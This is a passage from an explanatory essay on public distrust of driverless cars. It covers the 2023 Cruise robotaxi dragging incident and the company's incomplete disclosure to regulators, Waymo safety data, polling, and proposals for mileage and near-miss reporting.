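When a driverless car drives between cones and hits a worker, only the software has made a mistake, so people will presumably blame its maker. The two sets of experiments do not show whether people would blame the maker more for this than if the car had braked too late in heavy rain.

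### Cruise in San Francisco

People in San Francisco had strong opinions about robotaxis before the best-known crash. In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides across the city at all hours. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analyzed 325 public comments to the commission. Many described near misses, blocked emergency vehicles and sudden stops. One commenter complained of maneuvers "not in line with how a human driver would typically behave".

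People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, and most of these commenters had encountered the cars from outside rather than as passengers. Nordhoff's keyword counts are also rough. They include no sentences about illegal driving, although the study quotes several people who had seen robotaxis break traffic laws. Still, the comments describe specific events and contain information that crash statistics lack.

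On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The driver fled. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

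The first impact was the human driver's fault, and perhaps nobody could have avoided the second. The dragging, though, was a failure that a human driver would not have made. Engineers whom Cruise hired to review the crash concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

Cruise's staff met officials from California's DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and the agency learned of the dragging from another government body. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators but had trouble with their internet connection. They had not mentioned the dragging aloud, the firm found, and Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with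 correcting reports that their car, not the human driver, had caused the crash.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. In November, it recalled 950 cars to correct how the software responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money it would take to expand. Cruise had never resumed driverless service in San Francisco.

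The failure led to a software recall, and Cruise had a remedy within about five weeks. Cruise also agreed to pay penalties over how it reported the failure: $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal case over a false crash report.

The suspension is harder to attribute because the DMV cited both problems. The dragging alone might have justified taking the cars off the road until Cruise fixed them. A software fix would normally have shortened a suspension, but it did little for Cruise because regulators also had to decide whether to believe what the company told them about the fix. The DMV had already asked Cruise in August to halve its fleet after other incidents, so the company had little goodwill left.

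Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand in the same city. If people had mainly been reacting to the idea of a machine dragging someone, Waymo would probably have suffered more. The comparison is imperfect because no Waymo car had done anything similar, but it suggests that incomplete disclosure made the consequences for Cruise much worse. Incomplete disclosure does not by itself explain why the service ended. GM had been losing a great deal of money on Cruise, and another owner might have kept funding it.

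The public reaction also partly fits the findings of De Freitas and colleagues. The driver who hit the woman first and fled received far less attention than the robotaxi. Unlike the cars in those experiments, though, Cruise's car had made a serious mistake of its own.

### Does distrust reflect real uncertainty?

Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) argues that the public asks too much of driverless cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he says people have expected them to be flawless "while quietly accepting" human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year. He wants the standard to be progress, as it was for seat belts and airbags.

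The airbag comparison is helpful but supports only part of what Adkins wants. Early airbags killed some children and small adults in crashes they would otherwise have survived. American regulators had manufacturers redesign the airbags to inflate less forcefully, rather than banning them or accepting the deaths. People were right to be alarmed by the individual deaths, because those deaths revealed a fault that engineers could fix.

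Distrust can also be a reasonable response to missing evidence. The IIHS researchers warned that their findings may not apply to new areas or to other robotaxi companies, as Smart Cities Dive reported. Waymo's record is good evidence about Waymo, but someone asked in a poll about "driverless cars" in general has much less evidence to rely on.

Death rates are especially hard to measure because deaths are rare. At the human rate in the IIHS data, a fleet would have to drive about 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and about 750 million to show that it was five times lower. Shariff and colleagues point out that companies cannot collect that much data with test vehicles alone, so many people have to accept the cars before anyone knows exactly how safe they are.

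However, careful reasoning about evidence cannot explain all of the distrust. Only 15% of the people in YouGov's May poll said they were unsure whether a driverless car or an average driver was safer. Most were confident that the human was, and the best available evidence about Waymo contradicts them, at least for injuries on ordinary streets. People who are uncertain because they lack data should become less uncertain as the data improve. If their opinions do not change, something other than a lack of data is responsible.

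### What should public opinion count for?

A government that took the surveys literally would ban driverless cars until they were five times as safe as human drivers. The cars in the invented example, which cut yearly road deaths from 1,000 to 300, are only about 3.3 times as safe, so they would be banned and about 700 more people would die each year. Most participants were stating how they felt about a risk, and few can have considered these extra deaths, so their answers are a weak reason to make the standard so much stricter.

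A government cannot ignore the answers either, because safer cars save lives only if people use them. If 11% of driving shifted to cars that were 10% safer, crashes would fall by only about 1%. An early crash could also put people off for years. Shariff and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a driverless car rose from 63% to 73% between late 2017 and the spring of 2018, a period that included the death of Elaine Herzberg. A somewhat stricter standard at the start could therefore save more lives overall if it prevented such a setback. But this argument depends on forecasts of how people will behave, and what they say about imaginary cars is a poor guide to that.

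One alternative is to manage public fear. Kahl summarizes a proposal by Shariff and colleagues for "fear placebos", which are visible, inexpensive concessions that calm people without getting in manufacturers' way. Making a frightened pedestrian feel better has some value, but people who discover that a safety measure was only for show will have good reason to distrust the next one. Cruise's leaders worried about what people thought of the crash when they should have made sure that regulators knew what had happened.

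Public opinion deserves more weight on the question of who gets to decide. Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a robotaxi, cyclists and road workers do not choose to share the street with one. Some of the people who wrote to the commission in California complained that companies were experimenting on them without their consent. That complaint is legitimate even if they were wrong about crash rates. In YouGov's poll, 71% wanted more regulation of driverless cars, and some of them may have wanted more oversight rather than a ban.

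Governments can respond to that demand without deciding how many times safer a machine has to be. The United States still has no national requirement for robotaxi companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Requiring this, along with prompt publication of near misses and entries into closed lanes, would cost little and would not keep any safe cars off the road. People who distrust the cars could also use the data to check whether they are right.
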